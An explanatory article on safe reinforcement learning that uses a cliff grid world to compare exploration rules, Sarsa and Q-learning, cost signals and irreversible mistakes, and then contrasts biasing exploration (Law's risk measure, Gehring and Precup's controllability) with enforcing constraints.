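# Biasing exploration and enforcing constraints in safe reinforcement learning

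## How does a reinforcement learning agent explore, and where does danger enter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions work well. After each action, it receives a numerical score for the result and adjusts what it does next. The agent has to make mistakes to learn this way, and on a road or a factory floor a mistake can injure someone or wreck the machine. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit that harm. A designer can make the agent less likely to try dangerous actions, or can restrict it to behaviour that meets a stated safety condition. Both approaches build on the same basic learning process, which a very small example can show.

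### A grid with a cliff

A grid world is a board of cells where the agent occupies one cell at a time and moves up, down, left or right. In one example, the board has four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. An episode, meaning one attempt at the task, ends when the agent reaches the goal.

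The agent's cell is the *state*, its move is the *action*, and the −1 or −100 is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards, often with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In the cliff world it is 1, so the return is simply the sum of the rewards. The shortest route goes up one cell, right eleven cells along the edge of the cliff and down into the goal. It takes 13 moves and has a return of −13. A detour along the top row takes 17 moves and has a return of −17.

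The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,]$$

In the cell on the cliff's edge that is eight moves from the goal, going right is worth −8 if the agent follows the shortest route afterwards. Under the same assumption, going up or left is worth −10, because the agent wastes that move and needs another to undo it. Going down gives a reward of −100 and leaves 13 moves still to make, so it is worth −113. An agent that knew these four values could pick the largest, but at the beginning it knows none of them.

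### Why the agent must try what it does not understand

A simple learner keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action, often starting at zero. Each trial corrects only the entry for the action the agent took, so falling from one cell doesn't teach the agent that a step down from the neighbouring cell is also dangerous. Always taking the action with the highest estimate (the *greedy* choice) does not reliably avoid the cliff. All rewards in this grid are negative, so when estimates start at zero, the moves the agent has tried soon look worse than untried ones, which include the steps over the edge. In other problems, a greedy agent settles on the first tolerable option and never finds a better one.

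The usual remedy is to add randomness. Under *epsilon-greedy* choice the agent takes the greedy action most of the time and otherwise draws an action at random. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions available, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the probabilities as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon+\dfrac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|} & \text{if } a \text{ is the greedy action} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

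*Softmax* choice, also called Boltzmann exploration, grades the actions by their estimated values:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences between the value estimates affect the choice of action. Near zero the rule is almost greedy, and at high temperatures it is almost uniform. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the two rules on a two-action choice with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$. When the estimates are 4.90 and 5.10, epsilon-greedy takes the better action 95% of the time and softmax 55%. When they are 1.00 and 9.00, epsilon-greedy stays at 95%, while softmax takes the better action almost always.

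Suppose the agent at the cliff has already learned the four values above. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an $\epsilon$-greedy agent still steps off the edge on 2.5% of its visits to that cell, however often it has fallen before. Softmax takes the same step with a probability below $10^{-45}$ at a temperature of 1, but about 4% at a temperature of 50. Before the agent has learned anything, when all four estimates are zero, softmax steps off the edge with a probability of 25%, because it avoids danger only to the extent that the estimates already reflect it.

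Neither formula has a term for danger. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions". Ordinary training can include a very large number of random actions. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, trained an agent called Rainbow for a million steps in most of their test worlds and lowered its exploration rate linearly from 1.0 to 0.01 over the first 900,000. On that schedule, the agent chooses roughly 450,000 of its actions at random. Newer algorithms often build randomness into the objective. Soft actor-critic, a common method for robot control, rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, and its optimal policy is again a softmax over action values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that, in safety-critical settings, catastrophic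 actions therefore keep a nonzero probability.

### The policy that acts and the policy that learns

An exploring agent can involve two policies. The *behaviour policy* chooses the actions while the agent collects data, and the *target policy* is the one the agent is learning about. The two may be the same, or the agent may act randomly while it learns the value of a deterministic policy.

Sarsa and Q-learning, two standard algorithms, differ on this point. Each uses a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$ to move its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new target.

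| | Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Update | $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$ | $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$ |
| Next action in the target | $a'$, the action the agent really takes next | the action with the highest estimate, whatever the agent does next |
| Policy it evaluates | the behaviour policy, exploration included | the greedy policy, without exploration |

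Suppose the agent moves right along the edge into the cell described earlier. Its current estimate for that move is −9, and its next action, chosen at random, is to step down. Sarsa's target is −1 − 113 = −114, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate drops from −9 to −19.5. Q-learning's target is −1 − 8 = −9, because the best action in the new cell is still to go right, so its estimate stays at −9. The fall lowers the value of stepping down under both algorithms, but only Sarsa also lowers the value of the move into that cell.

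With $\epsilon = 0.1$, Sarsa's target for that move averages about −11.7 over many visits, compared with −9 for Q-learning, and the gap grows as each cell's lower estimate feeds into the estimate for the cell before it. Ten moves along the edge, each with a 2.5% chance of a 100-point penalty, reduce the return by about 25 points on average, while the detour along the top row reduces it by four. Sarsa therefore learns a path away from the cliff. Q-learning learns the path along the edge, which is the best one for an agent that never explores, and keeps falling for as long as it explores. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ it falls on more than one crossing in five, so it collects less reward than Sarsa while learning.

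Sarsa is cautious here because it accounts for its own random moves. If $\epsilon$ shrinks gradually to zero while the agent still tries everything often enough, Sarsa converges to the edge route too. Leike and colleagues built a small world that shows the same difference between Sarsa and Q-learning. A flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points but raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves mostly at random and takes far longer to reach a gold coin worth 50. An algorithm like Sarsa can learn that drinking leads to poor results, while Q-learning values the state after the drink as though the agent could still walk straight to the gold.

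Murphy explains that both algorithms are proven to converge to the optimal values in the tabular case if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. In the cliff world, those pairs include every step over the edge, so the guarantee of finding the best route depends on the agent falling infinitely often.

### Cost as a second signal

So far, falling is bad only because it scores −100, the same as a hundred moves. An agent that maximises expected return should therefore take a shortcut that saves two moves at a 1% risk of falling. A designer who dislikes this can raise the penalty, but the penalty does not specify how often the agent may fall. Leaving it out would be worse, because if a fall ended the episode with the ordinary score of −1, the best policy would be to walk off the cliff on the first move.

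Many safe reinforcement learning methods therefore record unsafe events in a separate signal, the *cost*, and use the reward only to describe the task. In the cliff world, the cost could be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the expected number of falls. The designer can then limit the average cost, limit the probability that the cost exceeds some level, or forbid any cost at all, without changing the reward.

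Safety Gymnasium is a suite of simulated robot problems that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses for its experiments. In its navigation tasks, the agent earns reward for moving towards a goal and incurs cost for touching hazards. In *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, a single event triggers some costs, such as a collision or leaving the permitted region, while other costs grow with the size of the breach, such as how far an agent rises above a ceiling.

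The timing of the signal also matters. An agent that receives a cost of 1 for falling learns about the cliff only after it has gone over. In Leike and colleagues' island world, the agent is a robot that is not waterproof and must reach a goal without touching the sea. It observes its distance to the nearest water at every step, so it can detect the danger in advance and, in principle, never touch the water.

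### Safety during training and safety afterwards

Once training is over, the designer can turn exploration off. *Learning to Play* (2026) does so before testing a Sarsa agent that drives a simulated taxi, on the grounds that the table by then contains the best action. If the Q-learning agent at the cliff also stops exploring after training, it can walk along the edge without ever falling, because nothing in that world is slippery. The finished policy is safe, even though the agent fell many times during training.

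Safety during training concerns what the behaviour policy does while the agent collects data, whereas safety in deployment concerns the policy the designer finally uses. García and Fernández include respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes" in their definition of the field, so a method can address either or both. Papers differ in which kind of safety they cover. *SafeAdapt* (2026) calls a policy safe if its greedy version picks a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists, so the cliff walker's falls during training don't matter. Leike and colleagues, however, require the island robot to stay out of the water while it is still learning.

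One way to measure safety during training is to average the cost over the whole of training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that this average misses how severe the unsafe behaviour was, and adds a measure of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. Fifty isolated unsafe steps and fifty consecutive ones have the same average, but overheating for fifty steps in a row is much worse for a motor.

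Safety during training may hardly matter if all the accidents happen in a simulator. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) doubt that simulation removes the problem for very general agents, which will eventually meet real-world situations that their training didn't prepare them for. An agent that keeps learning after release is exploring again, but it can no longer be reset after an accident.

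### When there is no way back

In the cliff world, an agent that falls returns to the start undamaged and can try again any number of times, whereas a real robot that falls off a cliff cannot try again.

A learning algorithm's performance is usually measured by its *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent collects and the reward a reference policy would have collected. A good algorithm drives the average regret per step towards zero. If an agent falls a hundred times, losing about 113 points each time, and then never falls again, it loses 11,300 points in total. That is about 0.01 per step over a million steps and 0.00001 over a billion. But if the first fall destroys the agent, it loses all the reward it would have earned later, so the total loss grows in proportion to the time horizon and the average never shrinks. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which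 cannot make up for a crash "by driving superbly later".

A world called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the danger of exploring. The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell in advance which is which. An agent that sets out to try both may get stuck in Hell, where it can't use what it has learned. Lowering Hell's reward does not help, because the agent first sees that reward after it arrives.

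According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory avoids this case by assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error. Some work resets the agent periodically, and some assumes that every state is reachable from every other. A less obvious form of the assumption is to compare the agent with the reference policy only on the states the agent has actually reached. An agent in Hell then does as well as the reference policy would there, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Discounting can also hide the loss. If the reward is always between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent's entire future is worth at most 100 points, so a large enough gain can outweigh even the agent's destruction.

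*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats the payoff in each round as the probability of getting through that round without an irreparable mistake. It multiplies the payoffs, whereas ordinary return adds them, so a later success cannot raise the product again. With a 99.9% chance of survival per round, an agent has about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rounds. The agent may ask a mentor for help, but in general any algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper proves an exception for mentors whose policy comes from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

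## What separates biasing exploration from enforcing a constraint?

García and Fernández divided the safe reinforcement learning literature into two families by what the designer changes. In one family, the designer changes the *optimisation criterion*, which decides which policy counts as best. Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies by expected return. To account for danger, the designer can rank them by their worst outcome, subtract a measure of risk from the return, or keep the return and accept only policies that satisfy a constraint. In the other family, the criterion stays the same and the designer changes how the agent explores. The agent might start with knowledge from demonstrations, or take a teacher's advice while it learns. It might also consult a *risk measure*, a number meant to rise with danger, each time it chooses an action, which García and Fernández call risk-directed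 exploration.

García and Fernández admit that the families overlap. An agent chooses its actions largely by the values it has learned so far, so changing what it maximises also changes what it tries. Constrained methods are also hard to classify, because the agent still maximises expected return. García and Fernández accept that these methods could be classed under exploration, but they hold that adding a constraint changes the criterion enough to class them there instead. *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation* (2019) repeats the division and the point that a new objective alters exploration indirectly.

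García and Fernández draw a sharper distinction between risk-directed exploration and constrained methods. Risk-directed methods, they write, "only introduce a bias in the exploration process", while constrained methods "must fulfill all the given constraints", even where a constraint permits a fixed probability of violation. They still find the two approaches "similar in spirit", since both can use the same risk measure. Their example is controllability, which Gehring and Precup use to steer an agent towards actions with predictable results. García and Fernández note that using controllability as a constraint instead would produce a different algorithm with different results.

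Suppose one action has an estimated value of 10 and a risk of 0.3, and another has a value of 4 and a risk of 0.1. A biased agent might subtract 20 times the risk from each value, which gives scores of 4 and 2, so it still favours the riskier action. With a weight of 40, the scores are −2 and 0, so the agent prefers the safer action, but it would switch back if the riskier action's estimated value rose above 12. Under a constraint that limits risk to 0.2, the agent may not take the riskier action, whatever its estimated value.

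### The two problems in symbols

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies. An agent with biased exploration looks for the best policy in the whole of $\Pi$, but collects its data with a skewed behaviour policy $b$:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G], \qquad \text{acting by}\quad b(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big((Q(s,a) - w\,\rho(s,a))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big((Q(s,a') - w\,\rho(s,a'))/\tau\big)}$$

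Here $\rho(s,a)$ is the risk measure and $w$ is its weight. Softmax is only one possible form for $b$. In the cliff world, let $\rho$ be 1 for a step over the edge and 0 for every other move. At a temperature of 1, a weight of $w = 5$ cuts an untrained agent's chance of stepping off the edge from 25% to about 0.2%, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

A constrained agent looks for the best policy in a smaller set, the *feasible set* $\Gamma$:

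$$\max_{\pi \in \Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G], \qquad \Gamma = \{\pi \in \Pi : h_i(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i\}$$

Each $h_i$ measures a property of the policy, such as its expected number of falls, and $d_i$ is the limit on that property. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this same form for all the constraints it compares.

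The shortcut in the earlier example saves two moves at a 1% risk of falling. A biased agent may rarely try it during training, but once its estimates are accurate and it stops exploring, it takes the shortcut every time. A constraint that limits the chance of a fall to 0.5% per episode excludes that policy from $\Gamma$. If nothing else can make the agent fall, the best policy left takes the shortcut in half of all episodes, which brings the risk to exactly 0.5%.

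The policy the agent is learning must belong to $\Gamma$, but the behaviour policy may violate this condition during training. García and Fernández describe constrained agents as exploring only within the safe set, but most later algorithms do not guarantee this. Wachi and colleagues record which algorithms guarantee safety during training and which only after convergence. Among the algorithms they list that learn by acting in the environment under a limit on expected total cost, only DOPE guarantees safety during training.

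### Three tests

The two problems differ in three ways, which give three questions to ask of any method:

1. Does it exclude any policy or action?
2. Does it state a permitted level of violations, which may be zero?
3. Does it change which policy counts as best?

The answers to all three questions are no for risk-directed exploration and usually yes for the constrained problem. The exception is when the best policy without the constraint already satisfies it, because that policy then remains the best. For many other methods, the answers are mixed.

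| Method | Excludes a policy or action? | States a permitted violation level? | Changes the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-directed exploration | No | No | No |
| Good initial values | No, though a very low value can have that effect | No | No |
| Fixed reward penalty | No | No | Yes, if it is large enough |
| Optional teacher advice | No | No | No |
| Teacher who takes control in some states | Yes, the agent's own choice in those states | No | No |
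| Action filter | Yes, actions it classes as unsafe | Usually zero, if its model is right | Unclear |
| Limit on expected cost | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the old best policy breaks the limit |

### Penalties and initial values

A reward penalty changes the agent's objective but leaves every policy available. In the general form that García and Fernández give, the agent maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] - \beta\,\omega$, where $\omega$ is a measure of risk, such as the probability of ending in an error state, and $\beta$ is its weight. If the penalty for a fall rises from 100 to 300 points, the shortcut stops being worthwhile, because a 1% risk of falling now lowers the expected return by three points and the shortcut saves only two. The same agent would still accept a 1% risk to save four moves.

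A designer can also search for the penalty that brings violations down to a chosen limit. Lagrangian methods do this by turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one with an adjustable penalty. The same penalty term can therefore be part of a constrained method, if the algorithm adjusts its weight until a limit holds, or be used alone with a fixed weight and no limit. Even the right penalty may not be enough to keep the agent within the limit. For the shortcut with its 0.5% limit, the right penalty is about 200 points. The agent then gets the same penalised return whether it takes the shortcut always, never or half the time, and only the limit rules out taking it every time.

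*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) sorts methods by how strongly they guarantee that constraints are satisfied. At the highest level the system always satisfies them, at the middle level it does so with a stated probability, and at the lowest level the method only encourages it to. Penalties and limits on expected cost are both placed at the lowest level. The two differ considerably by the three tests, but a limit on expected cost restricts only the average, so individual runs can still go badly wrong. A method that passes all three tests therefore enforces a constraint, but that constraint may be weak.

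Some changes to the reward leave the best policy alone. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, examines a kind that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer assigns every state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds this term to each reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the ten cells along the cliff's edge have a potential of −5 and all other cells have 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent loses five points when it steps onto the edge and gets them back when it leaves, so the edge route still has a return of −13 and remains the best. An ordinary penalty of five points for each step onto an edge cell would lower that route's return by 50 points, and the best path would run one row higher.

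Wiewiora proves that this extra reward has the same effect as a choice of initial values. He compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the extra reward and starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$, while the other receives no extra reward and starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. In the second agent's update, the estimate for the next state contributes $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ and the old estimate contributes $-\Phi(s)$, which together equal the missing reward. Given the same experiences, the two agents' estimates therefore change by the same amount at every step and always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax agents choose their next action with the same probabilities in both cases. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence "unrealistically strict" and notes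 that some forms of shaping provably speed up agents that learn a model of their environment. Still, potential-based shaping belongs with exploration bias even though it changes the reward, because the answer to all three questions is no.

A designer can also give the actions in a state different initial values. If a designer who knows where the cliff is sets the initial value of every step over the edge to −113, the agent acts there as if it had already learned the danger. A softmax agent at a temperature of 1 practically never steps off, while an epsilon-greedy agent still does so now and then. García and Fernández report that Song and colleagues drastically reduced the number of collisions in a grid world with well-chosen initial values, but warn that the agent can later wander into states it knows nothing about and that the bias can leave it with a worse policy. If the designer gives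 −113 to a move that is in fact safe, the softmax agent won't discover the mistake in any realistic amount of training, so the effect is much the same as forbidding the move.

### Teachers and action filters

The effect of a teacher's advice depends on whether the agent can ignore it. García and Fernández describe systems in which the agent may follow, refine or disregard a teacher's rules, and others that average the teacher's action with the agent's own. Such advice changes the probabilities of actions without ruling any out.

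A teacher can also take control from the agent. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) have the teacher do this whenever the agent's state is too far from every state it already knows. Beyond that distance the agent's choice has no effect, so the method excludes actions, but it doesn't set a permitted rate of accidents. In their survey, they concede that switching at a fixed distance may come too late to prevent damage. A later version gradually raises the probability of following the teacher as distance increases, which makes the method more like a bias.

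An *action filter* checks each action before the agent carries it out. In a design by Geramifard and colleagues, a function classifies each proposed action as safe or unsafe, and the teacher's action replaces any unsafe one. García and Fernández place this design in the exploration family, under teacher advice, although it forbids actions outright. Their two families therefore don't separate bias from constraint, since the exploration family contains both.

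A safety filter constrains the combined system of learner and filter, which can change that system's best policy, but the learner's own policy may still be unsafe. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents with and without filters on a pendulum task and two simulated spacecraft docking tasks. One type of filter predicts where a proposed action would lead and switches to a backup controller if the craft could no longer stay safe. The agent is rewarded for what happens after the correction, so an unsafe proposal can earn as much reward as a safe one. In the two-dimensional docking task, one group of agents trained this way succeeded in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. In the pendulum task, switching it off made no difference. Hamilton and colleagues also tried penalising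 the agent each time the filter stepped in, which changes the objective and gives the learner a reason to propose safe actions itself.

Filters are harder to classify when they must learn what is dangerous. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a *safety critic*, a learned function that estimates the probability of failure, to overestimate that probability. They prove an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. Brunke and colleagues still put the method at their lowest level because its filter relies on a learned estimate, and Wachi and colleagues list it without any safety guarantee. The method excludes actions and works with a stated limit, so it enforces a constraint by the first two tests. The disagreement is about how far to trust the estimate.

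### One phrase for both kinds

The term "safe exploration" refers to different kinds of method in different papers. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stay close to García and Fernández's 2015 division. They separate learning under constraints from safe exploration, by which they mean exploration modified by outside knowledge. Hamilton and colleagues start from the same two families but call them "reward shaping" and "safe exploration". They put constrained Markov decision processes, the standard setting for limits on expected cost, under reward shaping, and write that safe exploration keeps the agent "100% safe throughout the duration of training". García and Fernández had instead put the strict requirements on the constrained side.

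Brunke and colleagues use "safe exploration" for methods that restrict the agent to certain policies or correct its actions. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term for exploring while keeping to the constraints, and treats safety and exploration as goals that one algorithm will probably have to meet together.

Some methods combine a bias and a constraint. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel give the agent a bonus for uncovering unknown territory, but let it choose only among policies that keep a way back open with probability at least $\delta$. In one of their grid worlds, a move east would cut off the return path if an unseen square had one particular height out of five, so the move is safe with probability 0.8. With $\delta = 1$ the agent doesn't go east, even though the bonuses there are much higher, but with a low enough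 $\delta$ it does. *ActSafe* (2024) has the same structure. The agent seeks out the states where its model of the world is most uncertain, but only with policies it currently considers safe.

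## How does a risk measure change which actions are tried?

García and Fernández's survey lists two methods under risk-directed exploration. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, rates an action by how unpredictable its result is and how bad its next reward is likely to be. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, rate an action by how large the agent's prediction errors for it tend to be. In both methods, the agent combines this rating with the estimated action value to choose an action, then updates the value with an ordinary learning rule.

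### Law's measure of risk

People may call an action risky because it could turn out badly, or because they cannot tell how it will turn out. Law's measure covers both. For unpredictability it uses *entropy*, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(s,a) = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\log P(s' \mid s,a)$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The entropy is zero when the next state is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more states. Law combines it with the expected immediate reward $\bar r(s,a)$:

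$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = \lambda\,H(s,a) - (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\bar r(s,a)}{\max_{b}|\bar r(s,b)|}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The denominator is the largest absolute value of the expected reward in that state, so the fraction lies between −1 and 1. Because of the minus sign, a lower expected reward means a higher risk.

Suppose a robot stands near a hole. Falling in gives a reward of −1, and everything else gives 0. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips into one of two neighbouring cells with probability 0.1 each. One move leads straight into the hole, so its expected reward is −0.8. Another leads past the hole, and the robot falls only if it slips to one side, so the expected reward is −0.1. Both moves have an entropy of about 0.64, because the robot is equally likely to slip with either one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the move into the hole has a risk of 0.82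 and the move past it a risk of 0.38. The difference comes entirely from the reward term.

With $\lambda = 1$, the formula assigns zero risk to a move that is certain to end in the hole, because that move has zero entropy. The reward term compares an action only with the others in the same state. If the worst move has a one in a thousand chance of a fall and the others have none, its reward term is the same as if a fall were certain.

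Law built a grid with a cliff and a patch of slippery cells to test what each term of the risk measure contributes. Moves outside the patch always go as intended. With only the entropy term, the agent learned a path that stayed well away from the patch. With only the reward term, it still went around the patch but passed much closer to it. An ordinary softmax agent went straight through the patch.

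Law's formula includes only the reward of the next step, whereas García and Fernández describe the reward term as the expected return and say that risk-directed methods detect long-term danger. The extended formula in the main experiments looks two steps ahead, which helps near a cliff but does not detect a danger ten steps away.

### Combining risk with value

The agent turns each action's risk and value into a *risk-adjusted utility*, which replaces $Q$ in the softmax rule:

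$$U(s,a) = p\,\big(1 - \text{Risk}(s,a)\big) + (1-p)\,Q(s,a)$$

At $p = 0$ this is ordinary softmax, and at $p = 1$ the agent considers only risk. After each action, the agent updates $Q$ by Sarsa or Q-learning as usual and recalculates the risk.

Suppose an agent with a temperature of 0.05 chooses between two actions. The safe action has a risk of 0.2 and a value of 0.5, and the risky one has a risk of 0.6 and a value of 0.7.

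| $p$ | Utility of the safe action | Utility of the risky action | Chance of choosing the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 98% |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.37% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.03% |

The agent's value estimates for the two actions are the same in every row. Only the probability of choosing each action changes, and the risky action always has some chance of being chosen. At $p = 0.8$, the risky action would need a value of 2.1 to be as likely as the safe one. In a task where the best possible return is 1, as in Law's cliff experiments, no correct value estimate could make up for the difference in risk.

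For $p$ below 1, this rule is the general form of exploration bias from the previous section, with a weight of $w = p/(1-p)$ and a temperature of $\tau/(1-p)$. The higher temperature makes the agent choose worse actions more often, even when they are no safer. If two equally risky actions have values of 0 and −0.2, the agent picks the worse one 1.8% of the time at $p = 0$ and 31% of the time at $p = 0.8$. This happens because the factor $1-p$ shrinks the differences in value while $\tau$ stays the same. Multiplying $\tau$ by $1-p$ would remove the effect. Law noticed that bad actions became more likely and suggested that the safety term was raising the utility of good and bad actions alike, but adding the same amount to every action leaves a softmax unchanged.

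A designer can also use one risk estimate as both a weight and a limit. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a controller that discards every action with a predicted risk above a threshold, then takes the remaining action with the best risk-adjusted value. With a threshold of 0.1, neither action in the example would pass, so the controller would fall back on the one with the lower predicted risk.

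### Why not build caution into the values?

Many earlier methods made agents cautious by having them learn pessimistic values, but Law objects that this can make an agent far too pessimistic. In Heger's method, an agent values each action by the worst state it could lead to, however unlikely. Law reports that Gaskett tried this in a slippery cliff world and found that the agent learned to jump off the cliff from its starting square. In the worst case it would fall anyway, so walking first would only add to its penalty.

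Law also wants to keep immediate danger separate from long-term value, because an action can have high long-term value and still have a chance of killing the agent on the next step. If the agent combines the two into one number, it loses the true long-term value. Gehring and Precup make a similar argument for their method, in which the optimal values "are not polluted" by the safety measure. Neither method changes the update rule, but the data still come from a cautious agent, so under Sarsa the learned values describe that cautious behaviour.

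### Law's cliff experiments

Law tested the method in two grids of 20 by 20 cells. In one, the cliff is close enough that the agent can slip over it on the way to the goal. In the other, the cliff is far away and the agent has a short, clear path. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, falling gives −1, and either ends the episode. All other steps give 0. A move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a cell next to the intended one. Each agent trained for 100 episodes at a temperature of 0.05 with $\lambda = 0.5$, and Law averaged the results over 20 runs.

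Some agents were given a fixed risk model with the true probabilities and rewards. Others learned the model by counting how often each action led to each state. When the cliff was close by, Sarsa agents with the fixed model and intermediate values of $p$ collected more reward than ordinary softmax agents from the first episodes. Their model already identified the dangerous moves, so they could avoid the cliff while they learned the way to the goal.

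The agent with $p = 1$ had no such aim. It avoided immediate danger and otherwise wandered for some 40,000 steps per episode. It fell only about once every 57,000 steps, but its training episodes were so long that about 70% of them ended with a fall. When Law tested what this agent had learned, it reached the goal fairly well. The long episodes had given it a great deal of experience, and it had updated its action values throughout training without using them to choose actions.

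Learning the risk model made the method much less effective. In the grid with the nearby cliff, Sarsa agents needed about twice as many episodes to reach the same training score as they did with the fixed model. They also scored clearly worse in tests and could learn a worse policy than ordinary softmax. Q-learning agents were affected less and outperformed softmax with either model. When the cliff was far away, risk-directed Sarsa agents also outperformed softmax with either model, since they could go straight to the goal and hardly needed to know where the cliff was.

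Caution also affects how much the agent learns about its surroundings. In the grid with the nearby cliff, the learned model was most accurate at intermediate values of $p$. Law suggests that agents with $p = 0$ fell too soon to gather much data, while agents with $p = 1$ kept returning to the same places and learned little about the rest.

Law also compared a risk-directed agent with $p = 0.6$ to agents that seek novelty, preferring either the places they have visited least often or those they have not visited recently. These preferences help an agent cover a grid, but they send it towards the cliff for no benefit when the goal is nearby and the cliff is in the unvisited part. The risk-directed agent scored higher than both kinds of novelty-seeking agent and softmax, except when it had to learn the risk model with the cliff close by.

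These comparisons come from small grids, both with a route to the goal that avoids the cliff. Law concedes that if a cliff divided the agent from its food, a cautious agent might stay on the safe side and starve, so a fixed $p$ may be a poor choice. Law describes an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, could choose between a feeder that always gave three seeds and one that gave either none or six with equal probability. The birds preferred the reliable feeder at 19°C, when three seeds were enough to live on, but preferred the gamble at 1°C, when three were too few. An agent could adjust $p$ in a similar way, but Law leaves open how to do this.

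### Controllability: danger as surprise

Law's agent needs to know or estimate the probability of every outcome of every action, which is practical with 400 cells but not with a helicopter. Gehring and Precup start from the *temporal-difference error* $\delta$, the gap between what the agent predicted and what it then observed. This is the term in square brackets in Sarsa's update, so using it again costs almost nothing. The *controllability* of an action is minus the average size of the error, whether the surprise was good or bad:

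$$C(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\delta|\,\big], \qquad C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\,\big(|\delta| + C(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\alpha'$ is a learning rate smaller than the one for $Q$. Gehring and Precup average the absolute errors instead of using their variance, because squaring would let a few extreme errors dominate the estimate.

The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + wC(s,a)$, where $w$ is the weight given to controllability. In the experiments, it also sometimes takes a random action, as in epsilon-greedy selection. The controllability score does not affect these random actions, so a high $w$ does not make them safer.

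A large error can occur because the action's result is random or because the agent has not yet learned to predict it. As the agent learns, the second kind of error shrinks, leaving only the error due to randomness. Early in training, the method therefore favours actions the agent already understands over those that have surprised it. However, if every $C$ starts at zero, its highest possible value, the method treats untried actions as perfectly controllable.

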